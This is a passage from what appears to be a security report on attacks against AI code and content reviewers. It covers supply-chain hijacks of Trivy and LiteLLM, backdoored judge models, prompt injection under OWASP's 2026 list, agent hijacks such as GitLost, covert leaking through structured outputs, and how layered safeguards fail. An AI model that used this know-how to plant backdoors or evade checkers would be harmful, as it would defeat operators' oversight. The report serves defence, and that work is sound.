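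LiteLLM was one of the victims. Its build system ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version, so it fetched the hijacked scanner automatically, according to an account on HackerNoon. The malware stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, which TeamPCP used on 24 March to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says they were available for about three hours, but the publication and removal times in the HackerNoon account are about 45 minutes apart.

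These versions collected much the same kinds of credentials as the October one, plus the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The security company Hudson Rock later examined a 153 GB archive of stolen material. It contained 433,909 files, including 118,829 copies of data from build machines, and Hudson Rock linked these to 2,488 business domains, as eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the theft may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines, but this may be a count of files, since it almost exactly matches the number in the archive. The figure of about 2,500 organisations is more useful, though a stolen file from a company doesn't prove that anyone used it to break in there.

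LiteLLM then moved its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, so that a hijacked scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials, and began replacing its stored publishing keys with short-lived ones. These changes were sensible after the March attack but offered little protection in October, because an attacker who controls the release system doesn't need to steal a publishing key. The system signs and publishes whatever it builds, so the October malware carried LiteLLM's own signature.

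### reviewdog and Cyberhaven

A year before the Trivy attack, someone hijacked reviewdog, a free tool that posts the findings of code-checking programs as comments on pull requests. It runs inside a project's workflow, so it can read the code under review and may have access to the workflow's secrets. On 11 March 2025, between 18:42 and 20:31 UTC, the component that installs reviewdog contained malicious code that wrote those secrets into the workflow's log, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-30154* (2025). In a public repository, anyone can read that log. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) traces the change to an account the attacker had taken over.

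The theft may have led to a larger one. At around the same time, attackers hijacked tj-actions/changed-files, another popular GitHub component, which lists the files that a pull request changes. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) says the reviewdog break-in "potentially enabled" this second hijack, which exposed cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for publishing JavaScript packages, and private encryption keys. It is unclear how many secrets the attackers collected from either tool.

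Browser add-ons are vulnerable in the same way. Cyberhaven sells a Chrome add-on that stops employees from leaking confidential data, which requires access to the pages they visit and the data they enter. On 24 December 2024 a Cyberhaven employee followed an e-mail that appeared to come from Google's extension store and authorised an app that let the attacker publish updates to the add-on. The company says the malicious version was available for about a day over Christmas. It stole login cookies, which let a thief use an account without the password, and seemed to be aimed mainly at Facebook advertising accounts. The add-on had about 400,000 users, but only browsers that were running and updated during that day were at risk.

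### How updates and trust spread the harm

| Hijacked tool | How the attacker got in | How long the malicious version was available |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | Deceptive e-mail to an employee | About 25 hours |
| reviewdog, March 2025 | Hijacked account | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Access left over from an earlier theft | About 3 hours at first, then again on Docker Hub |
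| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 45 minutes to 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key nobody had cancelled | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as Docker images |

Such short periods were enough because many systems install the newest version automatically. In October, LiteLLM's Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malware.

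Developers can avoid this by pinning a component, which means setting the system to use one particular version. The October figures suggest that this helped. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 240,000 in the time the bad version was on PyPI. Wiz's figure of 49,000 is about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because downloads vary through the day, but most systems were probably set to install an older version.

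Pinning doesn't always work, though. Pinning to a tag failed in the Trivy attack because the attackers moved the tags. Pinning to a cryptographic fingerprint of the code is stronger, since any change to the code changes the fingerprint, but the pinned code may itself download something that isn't pinned. Several other reviewdog components fetched the hijacked installer when they ran, and OSV lists them as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method".

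Waiting a few days before installing updates would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because other people found them within hours. It would also have delayed security fixes, such as those for Gemini CLI and Claude Code. If everyone waited, malware might go undetected for longer.

Customers' trust in checking tools makes the damage worse. Companies let security scanners read all their code, which they would never let an unknown program do, because the scanners can't work without that access. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, told ITPro that TeamPCP deliberately targeted security-related tools because they run in places likely to contain valuable credentials. A malicious update also comes from the usual address and sometimes has a valid signature, which confirms only that the supplier's system produced the file.

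Attackers can then use the stolen credentials to hijack other tools, as they did in moving from Trivy to LiteLLM. Suppose malware reaches 1,000 build systems and 1% of them hold a key for publishing another widely used tool. The attacker can then hijack ten more tools, each with its own users. The attack can keep growing as long as each hijacked tool leads, on average, to more than one other. A scanner that does not need a company's data can therefore still cause a leak there, through a product that the company uses but the scanner's developers have never heard of.

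### Poisoned judges

The attackers in these cases wanted credentials. Someone who wants false verdicts could instead poison the checker's model by altering its training data or the model file so that a chosen signal, such as a rare word, produces a good verdict. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor.

Developers often train a judge on examples of content with the correct scores. An attacker who can change some of these examples adds the signal to poor answers and gives them top marks. The model learns that the signal predicts a high score, in the same way that it learns from any other feature. If J(x) is the trained judge's score for content x, and x + t is the same content with the signal added, the attacker wants:

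- J(x + t) to be close to the top mark, however bad x is
- J(x) to stay about the same as an honest judge's score

The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden. An operator who tests the judge on 10,000 ordinary submissions will see normal results, because none of those submissions contains the signal. The rule of three doesn't help, since it applies only to content like the test content. Cylance's bias towards text from a popular game, though apparently accidental, went unnoticed in much the same way.

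In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a judge's training data with a one-token signal, which tripled the score of the attacker's answers. When the attacker had the most control over the judge's training, the score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. They also trained judges to detect toxic prompts, as a chat filter does. With 10% of the training data poisoned, these judges passed toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time.

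One per cent of a set of 100,000 examples is 1,000 examples, each with a false score. A dishonest employee or a contractor who labels data could add that many much more easily than an outsider could. When the researchers assumed a weaker attacker, who could only plant material on the web for the developers to collect, scores rose by about 20%. Merging the poisoned judge's parameters with those of other judges brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero without making the judge noticeably worse at its job. But an operator can do this only if the model's parameters are available, and has to either suspect a problem or merge models as a routine precaution.

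Al Masoud and colleagues explain that a judge's parameters stay fixed while it evaluates content, and that it gets the details of its task from instructions and worked examples in the prompt. An attacker who wants to poison the parameters therefore has to act before the operator installs the model or when someone retrains it. Retraining on past mistakes may give outsiders an opening, because they write some of the content in the training data. Proofpoint makes this harder by having analysts confirm misses and false alarms before retraining. An attacker with access to the prompt could instead change the worked examples, which takes effect at once and requires no training.

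Model files carry the same supply-chain risks as other software. An operator who downloads an open model could get an altered copy from an account with a similar name, just as LiteLLM's release system took code from a lookalike repository. Files in some older formats can also contain programs that run when the model loads, so a malicious file could steal credentials without changing any verdicts. Checking a file's fingerprint can confirm that it is the one the supplier published, but not that the supplier's training data was clean.

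There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned judge model in a working review tool. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-made backdoor leaves the tool working normally for everyone except the attacker. But most attackers have easier options. Stolen cloud logins are useful within hours, and someone who controls a gateway such as LiteLLM can replace an unpoisoned model's verdict before it reaches the tool.

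## Where these attacks fall in OWASP's list of LLM risks

A stolen publishing key and a line of white text in a PDF need different defences, so security teams often work from a published list of risks to avoid preparing for one and overlooking the other. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes such lists for free. It is best known for its list of the top ten web application risks, and since 2023 it has also published a Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models.

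The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the latest edition as a guide for developers, architects and security teams, with attack scenarios and countermeasures for each risk. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells AI security testing.

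### The 2026 edition

OWASP released the third edition in early August 2026. The last column gives each entry's place in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised place, including logs | 2 |
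| 3 | Excessive Agency | Damaging actions that a system can take because it has too many functions, permissions or too much freedom | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, training data, add-ons and platforms | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with what a model learns from or looks up | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
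| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that is believable enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other material that users are not meant to see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in systems that look up text by similarity of meaning | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Model output that reaches another program without proper checks | 5 |

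The order above follows SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the OWASP document at length. TechFeed, summarising a Cyber Security News report, instead puts poisoning fourth and supply chain fifth.

The entry numbers change between editions, so a security report has to state which one it uses. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the current one. More than a week after the new edition's release, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest (Eric, 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*), so it was easy to use the wrong one at first.

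### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based earlier editions entirely on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public databases of software flaws and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted.

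The vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. In simplified form:

final score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

In an invented example, one risk scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 in the incident data. Its final score is 72.5, which is still high. Another risk scores 20 in the vote and 90 in the incident data, so its final score is 37.5, almost double its vote score. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders chose unequal weights because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the practitioners' judgement.

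The second example resembles what happened to Misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. This was the widest gap on the list, and Misinformation rose two places. The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, suggests that practitioners think mainly about attackers, whereas many damaging failures involve only a model that was wrong and a person or program that relied on it. A review tool can fail this way without an attack. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

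Both the vote and the incidents supported ranking Excessive Agency higher. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and fix its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but a checker that only has to return a verdict gains little from permission to change anything.

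### Why the records contain so little prompt injection

Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if incident counts alone had decided the ranking. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. The count could also be low because the risk is overrated.

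The count can't settle this, because it is the product of three unknown numbers:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes recorded

An incident database can contain the same number of entries whether good defences are holding off a large number of attackers or hardly anyone is attacking. If attackers make 10,000 attempts, 1% succeed and 10% of the successes are recorded, the database contains 10 incidents. It also contains 10 if attackers make only 100 attempts, half succeed and 20% of the successes are recorded.

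The criminal cases in the previous section partly support the sceptic. The attackers who hijacked Trivy, LiteLLM and Cyberhaven's add-on used stolen credentials or a deceptive e-mail, while most of the successful prompt injections against code review tools were researchers' demonstrations. Someone who can steal a cloud key directly has little reason to spend time extracting one through prompt injection.

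OWASP's explanation also fits poorly with the experiments. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually got past the defences, so filters probably don't stop many skilled attackers. Wilson himself thinks injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, and OWASP advises developers to assume that injection will succeed. Defences may still explain part of the low count, since filters stop crude attempts and a successful injection does little harm if the model has few permissions.

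The third number, the share recorded, probably matters a lot. None of the vendors affected by Comment and Control requested a catalogue entry for it, so a count based on public catalogues of software flaws could easily miss it. An attack that begins with an injection and ends with a stolen key might also be recorded as a leak rather than an injection.

Other collections give very different results. Adversa AI, a security company, reported in 2025 that simple prompts had caused 35% of real-world AI security incidents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify cases in the AI Incident Database, tags only about half of them as intentional, so that database may contain as many accidents as attacks. Collections also define incidents differently. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, by emmanuelgjr, includes published flaws and research demonstrations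 as well as real break-ins, and has an entry for every test in one vulnerability scanner.

The low count is therefore weak evidence for either side. Ranking prompt injection first may well overstate how likely it is to cause problems in an average LLM application. The ranking is easier to defend for review tools, because many people who submit content want a particular verdict and some recent models still obey hidden instructions.

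### Matching the attacks to the entries

One attack can involve several entries on the list. OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026). The outer ring contains the ways in, which are prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that carry an attack further, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the harmful results, which are leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation.

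Comment and Control involved three kinds of risk. It began with prompt injection, which was dangerous because the agents had excessive permissions, and it ended with a leaked credential. The next table lists each attack under the OWASP entry that best describes the weakness it exploited or the harm it caused.

| Attack | Main entry | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated verdict (hidden prompts in research papers) | Prompt Injection | The model obeys text that it was only meant to assess |
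| Leaked chats (Urban VPN, McKinsey's Lilli) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Outsiders could obtain private conversations |
| Excessive permissions (Comment and Control) | Excessive Agency | The agents had commands and keys that their tasks did not require |
| Hijacked component (Trivy, LiteLLM, reviewdog, Cyberhaven) | Supply Chain | The malware came through software that customers already trusted |
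| Poisoned judge (*BadJudge*) | Data and Model Poisoning | False training examples taught the judge to reward a chosen signal |
| Copied checker (Proofpoint) | Unbounded Consumption | This entry includes copying a model by querying it many times |
| Exposed rules (Lilli's system prompts) | Hidden Context Exposure | An intruder could read instructions that users never see |
| Verdict passed unchecked to another program (Qodo Merge on GitLab) | Improper Output Handling | GitLab carried out a line of the model's comment as a command |
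| Break-in through a settings file (CodeRabbit, Qodo Merge Pro) | None | A conventional program ran the attacker's code, without any help from the model |
| Evasion without an instruction (Cylance, reworded abstracts) | No good match | The attacker exploits what the checker has learned to reward |

Lilli appears twice in the table because the break-in exposed both chats and prompts. Its cause, SQL injection, belongs on OWASP's list for web applications, as do the flaws in CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge Pro. An operator who uses only the LLM list could miss the kind of flaw that exposed the most customers in these cases. The table includes Proofpoint's filter only by analogy, because the filter was not a large language model.

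The table omits Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concerns the similarity search that selects passages. Vo and colleagues' planted query words come closest, but they misled a judge that read the passages after they had been selected.

### Evasion without an instruction

Kaneko raised papers' scores by rewording their abstracts, without giving the reviewer any instructions. This could still be prompt injection under OWASP's definition. According to Respan, the definition covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether or not it contains an instruction.

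Prompt injection doesn't require a hostile author. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the corresponding entry in the previous edition of the list, gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job description to detect applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction then gives the description to a language model. By this standard, the prompts that ICML hid in papers to catch reviewers were also injections.

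Another part of the document suggests a narrower meaning, though. According to Respan, OWASP treats vector weaknesses as a different risk because they don't exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions. Kaneko's abstracts don't exploit that tendency either.

The literal definition is also hard to apply to a review tool, because the tool's verdict is supposed to depend on the submission. A clearer abstract may deserve a slightly higher score, and the definition sets no point at which good writing becomes an attack.

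The difference matters when an operator chooses defences, because a filter that looks for commands will not detect a reworded abstract. The Misinformation category describes the result of evasion quite well, since a false verdict is wrong output that someone may act on. But the measures OWASP recommends for that category, such as basing answers on authoritative sources, are mainly meant for models that make mistakes when no one is attacking them.

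The Cylance bypass falls outside the list because the product did not use a large language model. OWASP has a draft list for machine-learning systems in general, where evasion would fit more naturally, but AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), an anonymous reference page, describes the draft as dormant.

### Rank and probability

An operator cannot tell from a risk's rank how likely it is to affect a particular tool. To estimate that, the operator would need to know how many similar tools are in use and how many of them had an incident, but OWASP's records include only the number of incidents. Fifty incidents in a year, each affecting a different tool, would mean a risk of about 5% per tool if 1,000 tools were in use, but 0.005% if a million were.

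The list also uses a single ranking for very different applications. Excessive Agency is third, though it hardly applies to a checker like Jev, which has no tools. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to last, but it could be the most urgent risk for an AI code reviewer whose approval is enough to merge a change. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, warns against taking the drop as a sign of safety. He thinks the entry fell because the other risks became more urgent. OWASP also widened what it covers.

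Respan suggests going through the ten entries and naming the tool feature that makes each one possible. If no feature matches an entry, either the risk doesn't apply or the operator has overlooked part of the tool. Respan also advises reporting untested entries as untested, so that nobody mistakes them for passes.

### The companion list for agents

OWASP limits the LLM list to models that are components of an application. When a model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, OWASP refers developers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP published that list on 9 December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 people, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

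Mend.io proposes choosing between the lists by asking whether the model can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The LLM list covers a chat filter that only returns a label. Claude Code Security Review could run commands and post on GitHub, so its operators need the list for agents too.

The first entry on that list, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks that redirect an agent through content it reads. It describes Guan's pull request title more precisely than Prompt Injection does, because the title gave the agent a new task instead of just changing its verdict. The sixth entry, Memory and Context Poisoning, fits the attack on Codex workflows, which planted instructions in AGENTS.md for later stages to follow. On the LLM list, that attack would be another form of prompt injection.

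## Designing a review tool that limits the damage

OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells them in its 2026 list to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Developers should also give the model as few tools, functions and permissions as possible.

Red Hat describes a simple way to apply this advice, which is to give a model at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things or sending data out. A code reviewer always reads untrusted input, and if the code is private, it also has access to something sensitive. It therefore shouldn't be able to change anything or send data out on its own. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) is stricter. It treats a workflow that reads untrusted content on GitHub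 as high-risk if it also has any one of these: access to secrets, a file-reading tool or an outside channel.

### Rebuilding a code reviewer

Suppose a code reviewer runs as a single program on one server. For each pull request, it downloads the repository, runs conventional analysis programs, queries a language model and posts a comment. The server stores every submission, a key for the AI provider and the private key of a GitHub app that 1,000 customers have installed. An attacker who can run one command on the server gets both keys and all the submissions.

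A safer version divides the work among five programs:

| Program | What it receives | Keys it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | A pull request's number | A one-hour key to read one repository | Copy the code into the sandbox |
| Sandbox | The code | None | Run the analysis, query the model, fill in a form |
| Model gateway | Prompts from the sandbox | The AI provider's key | Forward prompts to the provider |
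| Poster | The completed form | A one-hour key to comment on one repository | Post one comment |
| Key issuer | A repository's name | The GitHub app's private key | Issue one-hour keys |

GitHub uses much of this pattern in Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents on repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share the same access. A misled agent that can run commands could therefore search settings files, login keys and logs for secrets.

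The first change is to read the submission in a sandbox that has no credentials and no open network access. GitHub runs its agent in a separate container behind a firewall, and the agent reaches its language model through a proxy that holds the provider's key and adds it to each request. This stops attackers from stealing keys, whether they exploit an ordinary flaw or mislead the model. CodeRabbit made a similar repair by moving Rubocop into its sandbox. The proxy does not prevent misuse of the model, though. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on it to tell the agent's requests from those of other code in the same container. Malicious code could therefore run up the operator's bill, so the proxy also needs a spending limit for each review.

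Inside the sandbox, the reviewer can't search the web or download a project's dependencies, so some tests will not run. Starting a fresh sandbox for each review also takes time. The operator can allow a short list of websites, as GitHub does, but an attacker may be able to send data out through any of them. Meged's attack on Claude Code leaked secrets through the download counts of a permitted site.

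GitHub also cleans the text of issues and comments before the agent reads it. The software rewrites HTML tags as plain text, replaces lookalike characters, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off anything beyond 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines. This removes some of the ways to hide malicious text. But a review tool that cuts off long submissions has to report them as incompletely reviewed. Otherwise, an attacker could put the malicious part at the end, where the tool won't read it.

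The second change is to have the model fill in a form instead of writing a comment. For each fault, the form might have fields for the file, the line number, a fault type from a fixed list and a severity level. Red Hat describes a general version of this design, in which a model without privileges turns dangerous text into data of a few approved types, and only that data reaches a model with privileges. A form would have prevented the attack in which GitLab ran a line of Qodo Merge's comment as a command, because the form has no field for a command.

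The drawback is that developers lose the explanations and suggested fixes. Red Hat also notes that agents can perform worse when the structured data leaves out context. An operator could let the model write an explanation for people to read, as long as no program acts on it.

A review tool can leak a secret even if it can only report findings by filling in a form. If each finding names one of 40 fault types, one of four severity levels and one of 1,000 lines, it has 40 × 4 × 1,000 = 160,000 possible values, or about 17.3 bits of information. Twenty findings could encode about 346 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit encryption key. On a public repository, anyone could then read the key from the published review. The form is therefore safe only if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing.

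The third change is to have a separate program post the result. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent can only request actions, and other jobs with their own permissions carry them out. GitHub holds the requests until the agent has finished. Fixed filters then check whether the owner permits each type of action, limit the number of actions and remove secrets and unwanted links. The posting program in the example would check that every file and line belongs to the pull request and post one comment. It could not edit code or approve or merge a change, so a misled model could not use it to do so. GitHub says this design adds one extra job. Developers also can't see any of the review until all of it is complete.

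An owner can weaken this protection by enabling GitHub's outputs that merge pull requests automatically. As another check, a second AI agent with no write access inspects the first agent's requests before the workflow acts on them, and the workflow stops if it detects a threat. By default both agents use the same AI engine, so they may well share weaknesses.

The fourth change is to issue short-lived keys that open only one repository. The access keys that GitHub issues to apps expire after an hour, and a developer can restrict them to named repositories and permissions. If the developer doesn't specify permissions, the key gets every permission the app has. A thief who steals a restricted key can reach one customer's repository for at most an hour, instead of all 1,000 customers' code. The key issuer still holds the app's private key, so it has to run separately from the reviewer and refuse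 requests that don't match an open pull request. The restriction also means the reviewer can't read a company's other repositories, so it may miss a fault that appears only when two projects interact.

A demonstration called GitLost shows why read-only keys also need this restriction. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how Noma Security attacked GitHub Agentic Workflows. In a public repository, its researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent then read a file in a private repository belonging to the same organisation and posted the contents in a public comment. The researchers didn't need to steal a key, because the agent already had permission to read both repositories and the workflow allowed it to comment.

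Noma said the flaw could not be fixed in code and proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared. A key that gave access to only the public repository would have prevented this leak, although Noma is right that no patch will stop a model from following instructions in an issue.

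The last change is to keep little data. After posting the comment, the operator deletes the sandbox and the copied code. It keeps the verdict, the time, a fingerprint of the code, and the versions of the model and criteria. An intruder then can't steal years of private code at once. To repeat a review, the operator can normally fetch the code again from the customer's repository, unless the customer has deleted it. Reviews take longer because the tool has to analyse the repository afresh each time. The operator also has fewer old submissions to search for signs of probing.

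### Rules enforced outside the model

The poster is a simple reference monitor, a program that checks every attempted action against a policy before the action takes effect. The idea dates from a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force. Anderson required such a program to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

A fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive the attacker's text is, but a model that usually resists an attack may fail on a later attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Adaptive attacks on it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

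Several research systems apply fixed rules to agents. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, then checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's office tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

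Most such results come from fixed sets of attacks. Many filters also looked strong against fixed sets until Nasr and colleagues attacked them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent against an attack adapted to its design, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent. They paired eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every injected task in that environment, and ran the whole test three times.

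Progent's rules are fixed while it checks a tool call, but a language model writes them and can relax them as the task proceeds. The adaptive attack exploited this by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The next table gives the attack success rate, the share of pairings in which the agent carried out the injected task.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
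|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (e-mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the attacks' average success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of the users' tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model kept writing and updating the rules.

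This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tried only one handwritten attack, and its polite wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not try attacks found by automated search or attacks that use only permitted actions. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle.

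A code reviewer should be easier to protect than a general office agent because it does the same job every time, so its operator can write the rules once by hand. Handwritten rules remove the model that the adaptive attack was designed to deceive, along with most of the extra model calls.

Rules about actions can't prevent a false verdict. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems do nothing about attacks whose only effect is misleading text, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from its goals. The problem is harder when untrusted content has to influence an action, as when an agent reads an e-mail and adds any meeting request to the calendar. A code reviewer that can approve changes has the same problem, because its approval has to depend on the submitted code. A rule can require a second, human approval, but it can't detect whether the first one was manipulated.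 People who have to confirm too many actions may also stop checking them properly.

### Using several checkers

Operators often try to reduce false verdicts by adding another checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of bad content, and the tool blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But if the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, the share is:

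0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

Among 1,000 attacks, 25 would then get through instead of two or three. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent and about 0.47 in the second example. The formula works only if both checkers judge the same items, and it leaves out false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 1% of good content and these errors are independent, the pair flags almost 2% of it.

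Munirathinam (April 2026) argued in *Beyond Pattern Matching* for combining checkers that look for very different signals. Avoiding several signals at once should be harder for an attacker than beating a single improved detector. The proposed signals include a sudden change in writing style, resemblance to known attacks even after rewording, and repeated near misses from the same source.

In small tests, each detector failed against an attack designed for it. One that looks for reworded commands caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced the words it recognised. The style detector needs at least 100 tokens by default. It caught all 20 ordinary attacks but none of the 20 shorter ones, all of which the full system still caught. With one of its classifiers switched off, the system caught 22 of 30 attacks hidden in business documents that had played no part in its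 design, while the style detector alone caught none.

These results show that text written to evade one detector often sets off another, but Munirathinam has not yet tested what happens when an attacker tries to evade the whole system. Adding the detector for reworded commands also raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on a set of harmless texts that resemble attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a system that combined seven safeguards with Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected chatbot. The safeguards included a filter for unnatural text, two detectors that read the chatbot's internal states, and a separate guard model. The researchers used an automated search to try to make the chatbot answer 100 harmful requests. They ran the search three times against each arrangement and measured the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

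The guard model did nearly all the work, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together reached 2%, too small a difference to show that the other six helped. The researchers then removed the guard model to see what the rest could do:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Strongest of the six safeguards, alone | 65% |
| Six safeguards, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
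| Six safeguards, attacked together | 57% |

The combination did better than its strongest member, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

There were also more false alarms than predicted. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. Used together, they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the chatbot generates its answer, so they can affect each other in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

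This is a poor test of strong, varied checkers, because several of the safeguards barely reacted to the attacks, and two blocked none of the 800 attack prompts. Much of the similarity between their failures also arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. The results may therefore apply more to adding weak checkers than to combining good ones. The safeguards' strength also depended on the attack. For example, a different method with a thirtieth of the search budget got past the guard model in 19% of attempts.

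*STACK* (2025) found that layered filters that stopped simple attacks could still fail against a staged one. It recommends making refusals look alike so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked them.

Munirathinam's argument is a good reason to try different signals, but checkers that work differently don't necessarily fail independently. The operator has to run them on the same items, count what gets past all of them, and then have testers attack the complete tool. A useful second signal is one an attacker can't change by rewording the submission. In paper review, a checker could compare the text extracted from a PDF with the text visible on the page. In code review, it could record whether the submitted program tries to open a network connection. Where an answer key exists, counterfactual evaluation adds another such signal.

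### Learning from live failures

Attackers keep finding new methods, so a checker that works well today may not next month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor uses failures in live traffic to update a small chat filter. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor.

An update begins when staff confirm a failure, such as a new jailbreak technique or a type of harmful request the filter never learned to recognise. They supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones teach the filter not to block everything on the same topic or in the same style. Another program checks the samples, keeps all those the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and discards some of the easy ones.

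The system next trains a new filter and measures its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. It installs the filter only if the score reaches 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If the filter fails this test, the system generates new data when the score is below 90 and otherwise gives the filter a second round of training.

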